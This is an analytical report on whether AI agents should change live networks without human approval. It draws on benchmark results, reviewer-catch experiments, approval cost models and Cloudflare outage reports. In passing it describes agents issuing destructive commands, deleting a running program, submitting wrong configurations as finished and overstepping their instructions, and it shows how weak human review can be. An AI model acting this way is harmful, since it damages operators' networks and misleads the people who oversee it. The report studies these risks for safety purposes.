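| – with no human oversight | 24% |
| Comfortable with AI making some live changes on its own, in some categories | 82% |
| Expect to run an AI-led operation within a year | 84% |

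Most people in the widely reported 80% figure want a person to approve what the AI does, which puts them closer to the view that AI should only propose changes. The 82% figure is better evidence for the permissive view. If the same 1,000 people answered both questions, at least 38% of them want human approval in general but would waive it for some kinds of change, because everyone else could account for at most 44 of the 82 points. Many managers seem to want human approval for some categories of change and not for others.

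It is unclear what the 51% is a share of. Desmond reports it as a share of all respondents, but one line in Cisco's preview gives it as a share of organisations that use AI. Three quarters of respondents use AI, so the second reading would make it about 38% of the whole sample. The preview also gives the number of respondents as 1,396, not 1,000. Infobae lists rerouting traffic among the changes that agents already make without prior approval, but gives no figure for how many companies allow it.

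The preview's account of the safeguards conflicts with its own numbers. It calls the conditions for trusting AI "unanimous" and includes approval gates among them, yet 24% endorse full autonomy with no human oversight, and nobody can want both for the same change. Cisco also sells what the survey recommends, and one of its product pages opens with the 51% figure. This doesn't make the answers false, but they measure how comfortable managers feel, and managers can feel comfortable while being wrong about West's capacity.

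### Setting limits on a routine change

Supporters of closed loops accept most of the safeguards in the other views. They grant permission by category, as Smith and Palin's registry does, and want changes to be reversible and logged. Of the managers surveyed, 69% demand detailed explanations of what agents do, and 36% require at least a full trace with a summary of the reasons and an audit after each action. The main difference is when errors are caught. A validator stops the 20/80 split before it reaches a customer, while a closed loop may detect it only when requests to West begin to fail.

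Permitting a whole category of change is too loose for routing. "Shift traffic between regions" covers both a move from a 60/40 split between East and West to 55/45 and a move to 20/80. The operator has to limit the size of each move and also how often the agent may act. Suppose the agent judges East by its average response time over the past five minutes and may move 5 points of traffic every minute. After the first move, the average still consists mostly of slow responses from before it, so the agent keeps moving traffic. By the time the average covers only responses since the first move, the agent has made five moves and the split is 35/65. West now receives 6,500 requests a second but can handle only 6,000. An agent that waited more than five minutes between moves would see the effect of each one before making the next.

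A fixed range would stop this too. Suppose traffic never exceeds 12,000 requests a second and the operator wants to keep 10% of each region's capacity in reserve. West's share can then safely be anywhere from 40% to 45%, and the agent could move within that range without an approval or a new capacity check. But the range is narrow. When East slows down, the agent can lower East's load only from 6,000 requests a second to 5,500, and a person or a validator has to approve any larger shift. The range is also safe only while both regions keep their capacity. If West loses half its machines, even 40% of normal traffic exceeds its remaining capacity by 1,000 requests a second, so the permission should lapse as soon as either region's capacity falls.

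## How often AI makes wrong network changes

How tightly an operator should limit an AI agent depends partly on how often the agent makes wrong changes. A wrong change can fail to fix an outage or make it worse. For example, if a fault has cut off a branch office and the agent's fix does nothing, the office stays offline until an engineer steps in, and the operator is no worse off than without the agent. A harmful change could cut off a second office too.

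In 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave language models laboratory networks to repair or configure, and measured how often the models failed to finish the job and how often they caused damage. In every experiment, at least some of the agents often failed to finish. The estimates of damage vary much more, from none to unsafe steps in about two-thirds of runs, partly because each group counted damage differently.

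### Scoring a repair

The largest test of AI repairs is Cornetto, a set of 231 broken networks with 20 to 754 routers each, described in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026). The layouts come from a public collection of real network maps, but the researchers generated the configuration files because companies keep theirs private. They put one to eight faults into each network, drawn from 27 kinds, such as a wrong address range on a link or a filter that blocks routes it should let through. The files for one network average 16,100 lines, and the faults change only about 50 of them.

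Each model received the network map, the files and a list of what had stopped working, and had one attempt to explain the faults and write the edits. A program then used Batfish to work out where packets would go after the edits and compared the result with the healthy network. The comparison covered reachability, isolation, waypoints, and whether traffic spread over the intended number of paths.

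Two scores keep the kinds of error apart. If the edits restore *F* of the broken properties, leave *U* of them broken, and break *R* properties that used to work, then

$$\text{repair score} = \frac{F}{F+U+R}, \qquad \text{regression rate} = \frac{R}{F+U+R}$$

Suppose a fault breaks 10 properties. One model's edits restore 6 of them, leave 4 broken and break 2 others, so 12 properties count toward its scores. Its repair score is 6/12, or 50%, and its regression rate is 2/12, or about 17%. Another model restores 5, leaves 5 broken and breaks no others. Its repair score is also 50%, but its regression rate is zero. Most operators would much prefer the second model's repair. A repair counts as complete only if it restores everything and breaks nothing.

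| Model | Repair score | Regression rate | Complete repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

Two of the nine models repaired almost nothing. Even GPT-5.2, the best of the nine, left about three quarters of the networks at least partly broken.

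A regression rate of 8.6% is an average over all the networks, so it does not mean that 8.6% of repairs did damage. A few very destructive repairs could produce the same average as many slightly harmful ones. The rate also isn't a share of all the properties that worked before the repair. The average fault in Cornetto breaks about 1,500 properties. With a fault of that size, a regression rate of 8.6% would mean about 140 newly broken properties, while roughly 11,000 others kept working. The 140 are a small fraction of the properties that had been working, but any one of them could be an office's path to the payment service.

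Models that made more repairs did not reliably cause less damage. GPT-5.2 did better on repairs than its predecessor, GPT-5.1, but had a higher regression rate. Claude 4.5 Opus completed nearly as many repairs as GPT-5.2 with less than half the regression rate, so an operator who worries most about damage would probably choose it, although it ranks fifth on repair score. A low regression rate means little by itself, since GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, had the lowest at 2.0% but a repair score of only 1.7%.

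Many of the failures were partial: when a network had several faults, models tended to find only some of them. Models also did worse as the files got longer. But the strongest models usually did better when they saw the whole network than when they saw only the files that contained faults. That makes sense, since an error in a router's settings often can't be detected without seeing its neighbours' settings.

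Some models identified a fault correctly and then wrote edits that did not fix it. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could therefore approve a bad change.

### Repairs with a verifier at hand

One attempt without any tools is a harsh test, since an engineer would look around, try something and check it. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, gave agents the same 231 networks and let them work in steps. An agent could open files one at a time, make an edit and change its mind. In some runs it could also call a verifier, which listed the properties that its edits had fixed, left broken or newly broken. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, whose single-attempt regression rate differs slightly from the one in the first experiment:

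| Setup | Repair score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| Up to 30 steps, no verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Up to 20 steps, with verifier | 42.7% | 0.9% |
| Up to 30 steps, with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Up to 30 steps, with verifier and all files supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |

Working in steps brought most of the improvement. The verifier cut the regression rate further, from 4.4% to 1.3%, but the repair score also fell, from 45.2% to 40.8%. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checking made the model more cautious about editing. The agent may also have had too few steps left for repairs after opening files. When GPT-5 mini had both the verifier and all the files from the start, it repaired more than it had without the verifier, and its regression rate stayed at 1.3%. A verifier can therefore reduce regressions without reducing repairs.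 With Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, the verifier improved both scores.

The 1.3% is probably too optimistic for a real network. The agent consulted the same verifier that scored it, and that verifier had a full list of what ought to work. A real operator's list has gaps, and an agent could break something missing from the list without anyone noticing.

However, this verifier was only advisory. The agent could submit a repair the verifier had flagged, and if the agent ran out of steps, the system submitted its edits so far. A change gate that rejected every repair with a regression would bring the regression rate to zero on the listed properties, but it would also block some repairs that did more good than harm.

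### Damage that a final test misses

Cornetto scores the network as it stands after the last edit. So does *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which has agents configure small emulated networks that run real router software. Its 480 tasks come from 96 templates, each with five different sets of names and addresses. They cover protocols such as OSPF and BGP, as well as tunnels and private networks that share the same equipment. An agent has 20 turns to read the settings, change them, run its own checks and submit. Hidden tests then examine the result.

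The researchers tested four models, each with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons at length before acting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without thinking did best, passing every test in 85.2% of tasks. With thinking it passed 73.8%, largely because it sometimes sent several commands in one turn, received an error message and stopped. Qwen3-8B without thinking did worst, passing 4.6%.

The best setting failed 71 tasks. In about 55 of them, the agent ran out of turns. In the other 16 or so, it submitted a wrong configuration as if it were finished. These failures are more worrying, because on a live network the operator would have no warning of the error.

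An agent can also pass every test and still make a harmful change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbids it. Suppose a task asks the agent to make a branch office reachable from headquarters, and the agent does so with a rule so broad that the company also announces its internal routes to an outside network. The agent would pass because the office is reachable, and no test would check for the leak unless the task had forbidden it. The 85.2% therefore measures how often the agent completed the task, and gives little information about whether it broke anything else on the network.

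The agent fixes other errors before the test begins. In one run, it wrote a rule that made a path less attractive for one block of addresses, then a similar rule for another block on the same port and in the same direction. The router replaced the first rule with the second without an error message. The agent noticed four turns later, when it read the configuration back, then repaired the rule and passed every test. On a live network, traffic would have taken the wrong path during those turns, which included a 30-second wait for the routers to settle.

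In the *NetArena* benchmark (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a run is safe only if the network obeys the safety rules after every action. This standard is hard to meet on long tasks. If each action independently has a 95% chance of being safe, an agent will get through ten actions safely only about 60% of the time.

The researchers tested five agents, built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, on thousands of generated problems in data-centre planning, routing repair and Kubernetes network rules. Their comparison with other benchmarks lists 44% of answers as correct and 35% as safe, but elsewhere the paper gives average correctness as 24%. If the 44% and 35% cover the same runs, in at least 9% of them the agent reached the right answer but did something unsafe on the way.

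Some of those unsafe actions were plainly harmful. One model assigned wrong addresses and broke working connections, and another deleted a running program. But the 35% does not mean that the agents did damage in the other 65% of runs, because in the routing problems an agent also loses safety points for a change that fails to fix the fault.

Long runs give an agent more time to make things worse. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) tested four models on five tasks based on exams for network engineers, with up to 100 turns each. GPT-5 did best, completing 24% of its runs overall, 60% on the basic task and 13% to 17% on the harder ones. In OSPF tasks, early mistakes with addresses broke the later steps that depended on them, and agents got stuck trying to fix the damage.

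The researchers also counted "meltdowns", which GPT-5 had in 38.7% of its runs, more than any other model. An agent melts down if it does any of the following:

- issues the same command four times in a row
- issues three destructive commands within five
- spends more than 25 turns with almost no progress
- runs ten diagnostic commands in a row without changing anything
- submits a solution with a very low score

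Only the destructive commands do damage, but according to Twabi and colleagues they drove GPT-5's high meltdown rate. When an agent is building a network from nothing, a destructive command mostly erases the agent's own earlier work. On a live network, the same command could erase someone else's. Llama-3.3 had the lowest meltdown rate, 21.3%, mainly because it stopped after 3.6 turns on average. These percentages are based on few runs. The paper describes 25 repetitions of each task, but its total of 75 runs per model implies 15.

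A correct configuration can also cause trouble when a program applies it a second time, for example to correct drift. In an example from Twabi and colleagues, one line stops a router from sending hello messages to its neighbours on all ports, and the next line turns the messages back on for one port. This is harmless on a new router, but on a working one the neighbour may miss a message between the two changes, treat the router as down and briefly drop the connection.

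### A raw shell and a typed request

So far, results have differed more between models than between tools. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti et al., 2026) kept the model and its instructions the same and varied how the model could change the network. The emulated network had about 25 machines and already carried services for other customers.

In some runs the agent had a raw shell, a command line that accepts almost anything. In others it made a typed request, a form with fixed fields that describes the desired service. A separate program then turned the request into commands, applied them as one transaction, tested the result and undid all the changes if the test failed.

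In one task, the agent had to add two sites, move two and remove one for a customer with 25 sites. With the raw shell, it failed all six runs, each time reaching its 40-step limit after setting up about 85% of the required connections. With the typed request, it succeeded in all six runs and needed three steps.

Six pairs of runs are enough for this comparison, though the sample is small. Both runs in a pair started from the same network. If the two interfaces were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded when the other failed. The chance that the same interface would be the only one to succeed in all six pairs is then 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

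GÉANT's engineers had reached a similar conclusion, without counting errors, when they moved the critical steps of their workflow into ordinary code. But someone has to write and test the code behind the form, and the agent can request only what its designers thought of, so an engineer who needs an unusual routing policy may find no field for it.

No run damaged another customer's service, whichever interface the agent used. That includes 60 runs of a simpler task with the shell and two restricted versions of it, and 16 runs in which the researchers disturbed the network with lost packets and isolated machines. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this mostly to the network's design. Its routers kept a separate routing table for each customer, so a mistake in one table could not affect the others. The agents also tended to abandon a task when they got stuck. One of the restricted shells forbade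 a list of destructive commands, but this made no difference to damage because there was none to prevent. A service whose customers all share one set of rules, such as a common firewall, would be a harder test.

### The rule of three

Zero damage sounds conclusive, but it depends on the number of runs. If an agent does damage in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, just as for a bad path passing a canary. To find the highest damage rate that remains plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

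$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if n runs cause no damage, the 95% upper confidence limit on the damage rate is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 20 runs without damage, the rate could still be as high as 3/20, or 15%.

| Clean runs in a row | Highest plausible damage rate (rule of three) | Exact value |
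|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 88 | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The row for 88 combines all the runs in ANI-Gamut, which is fair only if every interface and task carried the same risk. The typed request, the interface an operator would most want to use, had only ten runs. Its true damage rate might be zero, but ten clean runs cannot rule out a rate of one in four.

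An agent that makes 50 changes a day and damages something in 15% of them would cause seven or eight incidents a day. Bracciale and colleagues think operators need a rate of about one in 100,000. Confirming that rate by testing would take 300,000 runs without damage, or more than 16 years at 50 a day. Nobody will test an agent for that long, so an operator who needs such a low rate has to get it from the network's design, such as separate routing tables or a change gate.

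Small samples also hide differences between agents. In NetArena's Kubernetes problems, two agents looked about equally safe after 150 problems. After 2,000, one of them, a GPT-4o agent, was noticeably less safe.

### Newer models and live networks

Most of the models in these experiments are weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 Opus came out in late 2025, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 are older. The strongest current models would almost certainly repair more of Cornetto's networks and finish more of NetAgentBench's tasks.

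It is harder to predict how much damage more capable models would do. GPT-5.2 had a higher regression rate than GPT-5.1, and GPT-5 had both the most successes and the most meltdowns of the four models in its test. A more capable model may attempt more ambitious changes, which gives it more chances to break things until it also gets better at checking its work. However, Claude 4.5 Opus was good at repairs and still broke relatively little.

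These are also laboratory networks, which are harder than live ones in some ways and easier in others. A Cornetto network can have eight unrelated faults at once, and the model has no record of recent changes. A real outage often follows a single change that the on-call engineer can look up. A model that completes 25% of Cornetto's repairs may therefore do much better on ordinary ones, and its failure rate on Cornetto does not measure how often it would get routine changes wrong.

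Live networks, however, contain far more that an agent could break. Bracciale and colleagues estimate that a live network has 100 to 1,000 times as many configuration items as their test network. NetConfArena's networks are also small, and its tasks leave out rollbacks and equipment from several manufacturers.

Cornetto and NetConfArena also largely leave out traffic volume, so a change that causes an overload like the one from the 20/80 split could pass their tests. Liu and colleagues state that their measurements do not cover delay or congestion.

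These experiments also did not give engineers the same problems, so they cannot show whether agents make fewer mistakes than people, as Kerravala expects. An operator could get closer to an answer by running an agent in shadow mode on its own network and having engineers compare each proposal with their own changes. If 300 proposals in a row contained nothing harmful, then by the rule of three the operator could be about 95% confident that the agent's rate of harmful proposals was below 1% for that kind of change on that network.

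## What human approval catches and what waiting for it costs

Whether a person should have to approve an agent's changes depends on how often the agent makes harmful ones, how many of those the person would notice, and how much harm the delay causes. The fault the agent is trying to repair continues while an engineer reads the proposal, whereas with canary-only autonomy or closed-loop operation the repair starts at once.

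### When approval is worth the wait

A short calculation puts the harm and the delay on one scale. Let *q* be the probability that a proposed change is harmful, *H* the minutes of harm it would do if it went live, *r* the share of harmful changes that reviewers catch, and *d* the minutes by which approval delays a repair. On average, approval prevents *q* × *r* × *H* minutes of harm and adds *d* minutes of waiting, so it pays when

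$$q \times r \times H > d$$

Suppose a harmful change would take a service down for 360 minutes, about as long as Cloudflare's six-hour outage in February 2026. Suppose also that reviewers catch half of such changes and that approval takes 15 minutes. Over 100 proposals, the waiting adds up to 1,500 minutes. Each harmful change that reviewers stop prevents 360 minutes of downtime, so they have to stop more than four to prevent more downtime than the waiting adds up to. Because they catch only half, this requires more than 8.3% of proposals to be harmful, which is 15 / (0.5 × 360).

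The threshold rises quickly if a bad change would do less harm or if reviewers catch fewer of them. Two experiments with people who reviewed AI agents' actions produced the catch rates of 13.6% and 75.8%:

| Harm from one bad change | Reviewers catch 13.6% | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 75.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 minutes | 30.6% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| 120 minutes | 91.9% | 25% | 16.5% |
| 60 minutes | never pays | 50% | 33% |
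| 18 minutes | never pays | never pays | never pays |

The last row describes a 5% canary that fails every request for six hours. A controller that rolls back the canary sooner reduces the harm further, so waiting 15 minutes for approval is not worthwhile for any fault that a canary can reveal.

The formula also weights a minute of waiting the same as a minute of outage, which is often wrong. If East's slowness affects a tenth of customers and a bad change would cut off everyone, 15 minutes of waiting does as much harm as 1.5 minutes of full outage, and the threshold falls from 8.3% to 0.83%. If nothing is broken and the agent is only proposing a cheaper route for next week, waiting does almost no harm beyond taking up the engineer's time. The case for letting AI act without approval is much stronger for repairs during a serious outage than for planned changes.

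### How many harmful changes reviewers notice

Measurements of *r* vary widely and come from software development and office tasks. Nobody seems to have published one for engineers who approve routing changes.

The lowest figures are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about an AI agent that writes programs and runs commands. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused only six of the commands that the check missed, so the testers and the check together would have stopped 943.

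Anthropic was arguing for the automatic check, which it had just made the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and an engineer on call for East and West would probably read more carefully.

Claude Code's real users accept 97% of its permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because most requests are for harmless commands, and even a perfect reviewer would accept nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections may be unrelated to danger, but people seem to read a whole plan more closely than a single command. An agent moving traffic in eight steps should probably ask once, showing the start and the end, instead of eight times.

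What reviewers see makes a large difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent asked to send the auditor a file, which looked fine, but it had earlier filled that file with raw invoice rows. Four groups of 20 people each saw a different approval screen:

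| What the screen showed | Harmful requests refused | Good requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, such as the file and the recipient | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restrictions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

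The difference between the last two screens could be chance, but both did much better than the short description. Routing has a version of the invoice problem. An engineer who sees only the last of four 10-point moves can't tell that the split has gone from 60/40 to 20/80, so the screen should show the total shift as well as the predicted loads.

Half of these requests were harmful, which keeps a reviewer alert. On a real network, an engineer may approve a hundred good changes before a harmful one arrives, so Anthropic's testers may be the closer comparison.

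The formula also leaves out the delay from refusing good requests. If reviewers refuse 14.2% of good repairs and each refusal adds 30 minutes, the average good repair takes about four minutes longer. With a catch rate of one half, this delay raises the 8.3% threshold to about 10.5%.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. An approval screen with a button for "yes" and a form for "no" would encourage the same behaviour.

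Experts seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found the bias with studies that did not. Many that found it used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none.

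The closest evidence from networks is about AI advice. Nakamura (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, gave 105 engineers a chatbot while they built and ran a large exhibition network, and 68.1% of their ratings of it were positive. The engineers clearly did not approve of everything it told them, but the ratings do not measure how many wrong answers they believed. Budichenko (2026), in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a conference talk for engineers who run large services, says that people rubber-stamp AI's suggestions, so human review doesn't work. But in the same slides, Budichenko advises against letting AI take high-risk actions without approval.

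Giving the reviewer an AI-written review may not help much. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert programmers received such reviews. The programmers found more minor faults but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time, because the AI's comments drew their attention to the wrong places. An AI-written impact assessment for a routing change could misdirect a reviewer in the same way.

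### Approval boards before AI agents

Companies have long experience with approving changes that people write. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme, studies how organisations build and release software. Its *State of DevOps 2019* found that respondents whose companies sent significant changes to an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Extra approvals led companies to release larger batches less often, and larger batches are more likely to fail.

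DORA's evidence comes from a survey of software teams, so it can't establish cause. DORA points out that companies with many failures often respond by adding approvals. Its criticism also doesn't apply to all approval, because it recommends that a teammate approve every change, with automatic tests in support. An on-call engineer reviewing an agent's proposal is closer to that recommendation than to a board that meets every two weeks. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports that good change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not.

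*Implementing technology change*, a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, examined more than a million technology changes that banks and other firms made in 2019. Review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some boards rejected none all year. Since 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, a board that rejected none probably let some bad ones through, though a high approval rate is not a fault in itself if most proposals are good.

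AI has since increased the number of changes to review. DORA's 2025 survey linked greater AI use to faster delivery and more instability, and Google Cloud (2025) expects instability wherever the volume of changes grows without strong automated tests and fast feedback. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analysed comments from 1,110 Google engineers and found that much of the time AI saved in writing code went into checking it, and that work often fell to reviewers.

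The AI-written changes may not be worse. *State of DevOps* and its successors rely on self-reported data, whereas *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked changes at one company. Within a week of an AI-written change, programmers fixed a bug 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also added a feature 4.8 points more often. They seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs, though the study could not link each fix to a particular change.

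### Why a benchmark score is not q

The repair benchmarks are an unreliable source for *q*. GPT-5.2 left about three quarters of Cornetto's networks at least partly broken, but most of those failures were incomplete repairs rather than new damage, and a laboratory score can be too high or too low for a live network. If *q* were 75%, approval would prevent 135 minutes of harm per proposal, against 15 minutes lost to waiting, and would clearly be justified.

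The FCA's figures lead to the opposite conclusion. Only 1.6% of the changes it examined caused an incident. At that rate, approval would prevent 2.9 minutes of harm, far less than the 15 minutes lost by waiting for it. However, people wrote those changes, and many had already passed a review. If reviewers had stopped half of the harmful ones, about 3% would have been harmful before review, and approval would still prevent only about six minutes of harm. The case for approval is weaker still because few of those incidents can have lasted the six hours assumed here.

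A validator that rejects overloads and broken paths before review also lowers *q*, because fewer harmful proposals reach the reviewer. Those that remain are probably harder to notice, so *r* falls too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm an agent's steps, recommends estimating error rates from real use, such as deployment logs, and not from benchmark scores alone. For a network, the logs need to be separate for each kind of change, because an agent that reliably restores VLANs may still be bad at choosing traffic splits.

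### Sorting changes by risk

A single value of *q* hides how much riskier some changes are than others. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from past incidents to give each software change a risk score. The paper gives an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

Suppose an operator had a score that good and an overall rate of 1.6%. The flagged tenth would contain 60% of the harmful changes, so 9.6% of the flagged changes would be harmful, and approval would prevent 17 minutes of harm for each 15-minute wait. Only about 0.7% of the other changes would be harmful, and approval would prevent 1.3 minutes of harm for each wait. Most of the waiting would be wasted if people reviewed every change, but reviewing only the flagged tenth would prevent slightly more minutes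 of harm than it added in waiting.

Meta releases low-risk changes without human approval if they also pass an AI review and automatic tests. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released over 331,000 of them. The released changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often as others, and engineers reversed them a third as often. This mostly shows that the risk score picks out safe changes, since people reviewed the risky ones, which would have caused more trouble anyway.

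Meta's rules for AI-written changes would transfer well to networks. Before a type of task can skip human review, it has to go 60 days without causing an incident, with few reversals and few rejections by people. Each type also has a daily limit, and Meta permanently bars some types that have caused incidents. An operator could use these terms to pre-approve restoring a missing VLAN, because a mistake affects only a port or two and the office is offline until the VLAN is restored. A person would review changes to BGP policy, because they can cut off every customer, take time to undo and are rarely urgent.

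Pre-approval saves work only if the rules allow or block actions without asking a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. People who judged every action approved about 40% of those seven. Others wrote standing rules in advance and set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me". They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18 but let through about 60% of the overreach, mostly by approving it when asked. An engineer who sets "ask" for every category of routing change will still have to judge each change as it comes up, even in the middle of an outage.

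Some low-risk changes still deserve a look, because errors can build on each other. An agent that records the wrong capacity for West may base ten later splits on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a review cost *c* per action, an expected harm *h* from an unreviewed action, and a factor *β* for how strongly unreviewed errors spread. When *h* is below *c*, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is

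$$a^* = \frac{c - h}{2\beta h}$$

or all of them, if the formula gives more than 1. With harm at a third of the review cost and *β* at about 1.28, the answer is 78%, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. The formula is a conceptual model without measured values, but it gives a reason to check a random sample of routine changes even when no single one justifies a review.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that permission requests show whether an action can be undone, which would help engineers focus their attention where *H* is large. When requests aren't sorted in some way, people tend to sort them badly themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents. In 80 of them, a user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

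### Emergencies

The approval delay, *d*, matters most during a serious outage. If East's capacity falls to 3,000 requests a second, waiting 15 minutes for approval to move to a 40/60 traffic split would lose 1.8 million requests.

Hossain and colleagues' reviewers took well under a minute to decide, so most of those 15 minutes are probably spent reaching an engineer, who may be asleep. If an engineer already at the screen can approve a change in two minutes, the threshold in the first example falls from 8.3% to 1.1%. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises companies to make the normal approval process fast enough to use in emergencies.

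Many companies have a separate, shorter approval process for emergency changes. The FCA counted over 33,000 of these changes, and 1.5% of them caused a new incident, slightly less than the rate for changes in general. Lighter checks do not seem to have done obvious harm, but an incident was often already open, so a bad repair may not have been counted as a new one. People may also be tempted to overuse the shorter process, and some firms labelled almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. An operator can limit this by listing in advance the few repairs that qualify, such as a traffic shift within the capacity of both regions, and reviewing each use afterwards.

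### What the calculation leaves out

Defenders of approval can accept this arithmetic and still object that it counts only minutes. Regulators often require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that no one person controls it from start to finish. The security standard for payment cards is one example. A company under such a rule needs a named approver even if that person catches few problems. AI may make the rule harder to satisfy, because when an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, no second person is involved. DORA recommends having a teammate approve the change and recording the approval in the team's ordinary tools.

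Defenders also point to errors that no automatic check was written for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in short programs and had AI models review them. A model found textbook bugs every time. Other bugs violated only a convention of the trade, such as an aircraft maintenance alert that waited for both of two limits when either should have triggered it. Detection rates for these ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model.

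Networks have many conventions that automatic checks don't cover. For example, a contract may forbid a customer's data from leaving the European Union, and only the engineer who negotiated the link may remember this. That engineer would reject a faster route through another continent, but a validator without the rule would accept it, and so would a colleague who had never seen the contract. Approval therefore helps here only if the right person does it. After one rejection, the team can add the restriction to its automatic tests.

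Reviewing also keeps engineers in practice. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), many programmers value code review because it spreads knowledge and trains reviewers to notice subtle faults. Automating review removes that training, so the engineers who still judge the hardest changes get worse at it. These are opinions, not measurements, but the risk is easy to see for an engineer who approves only two BGP changes a month. Reviewing a random sample of routine changes as well would give that engineer practice.

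## Whether checks and staged rollouts would have stopped real outages

Arguments about approval, validators and canaries mostly rest on invented cases and laboratory networks. Large operators have tried versions of all three on live networks, and some publish detailed outage reports when one fails. These reports usually explain what made the change, which gates it passed and why those gates did not stop it. The changes were made by engineers or ordinary software, not AI agents, but a gate that lets through an engineer's bad change would probably let through the same change from an agent.

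### Two Cloudflare changes that skipped the canary

Cloudflare scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, using a file of traits, called features, that a program regenerates every five minutes and sends to every machine in the network. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains how that file took down much of the company's traffic. Engineers had changed the permissions on the database from which the program builds the file. The program's query asked for a table's columns without specifying the database, so under the new permissions it listed them a second time from an underlying copy. The file grew from about 60 features to more than the 200 that the proxies could load. Newer proxies crashed on reading it, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

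No person approves these files, and nobody could carefully review 288 a day. A validator would only have needed to count the features to catch the fault. A canary would probably have worked too, since an automatic test detected the fault three minutes after the first errors. Without either, it took about three hours to restore most traffic.

Cloudflare did stage the database change, updating one part of the cluster at a time, but this did not help because the fault showed up in the proxies and not in the database. The staging also made the outage harder to diagnose. The program produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the cluster its query reached, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. A canary that counted only server errors would also have missed some of the damage. Older proxies did not crash, but they gave every request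 a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away real visitors.

The second outage came 17 days later, while engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. As they gradually rolled out a change that let Cloudflare's firewall inspect up to 1 MB of each request instead of 128 KB, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), this exposed a mistake that had been in the code for years. The software skipped the tool's rule, then tried to read the rule's result and failed because there was none.

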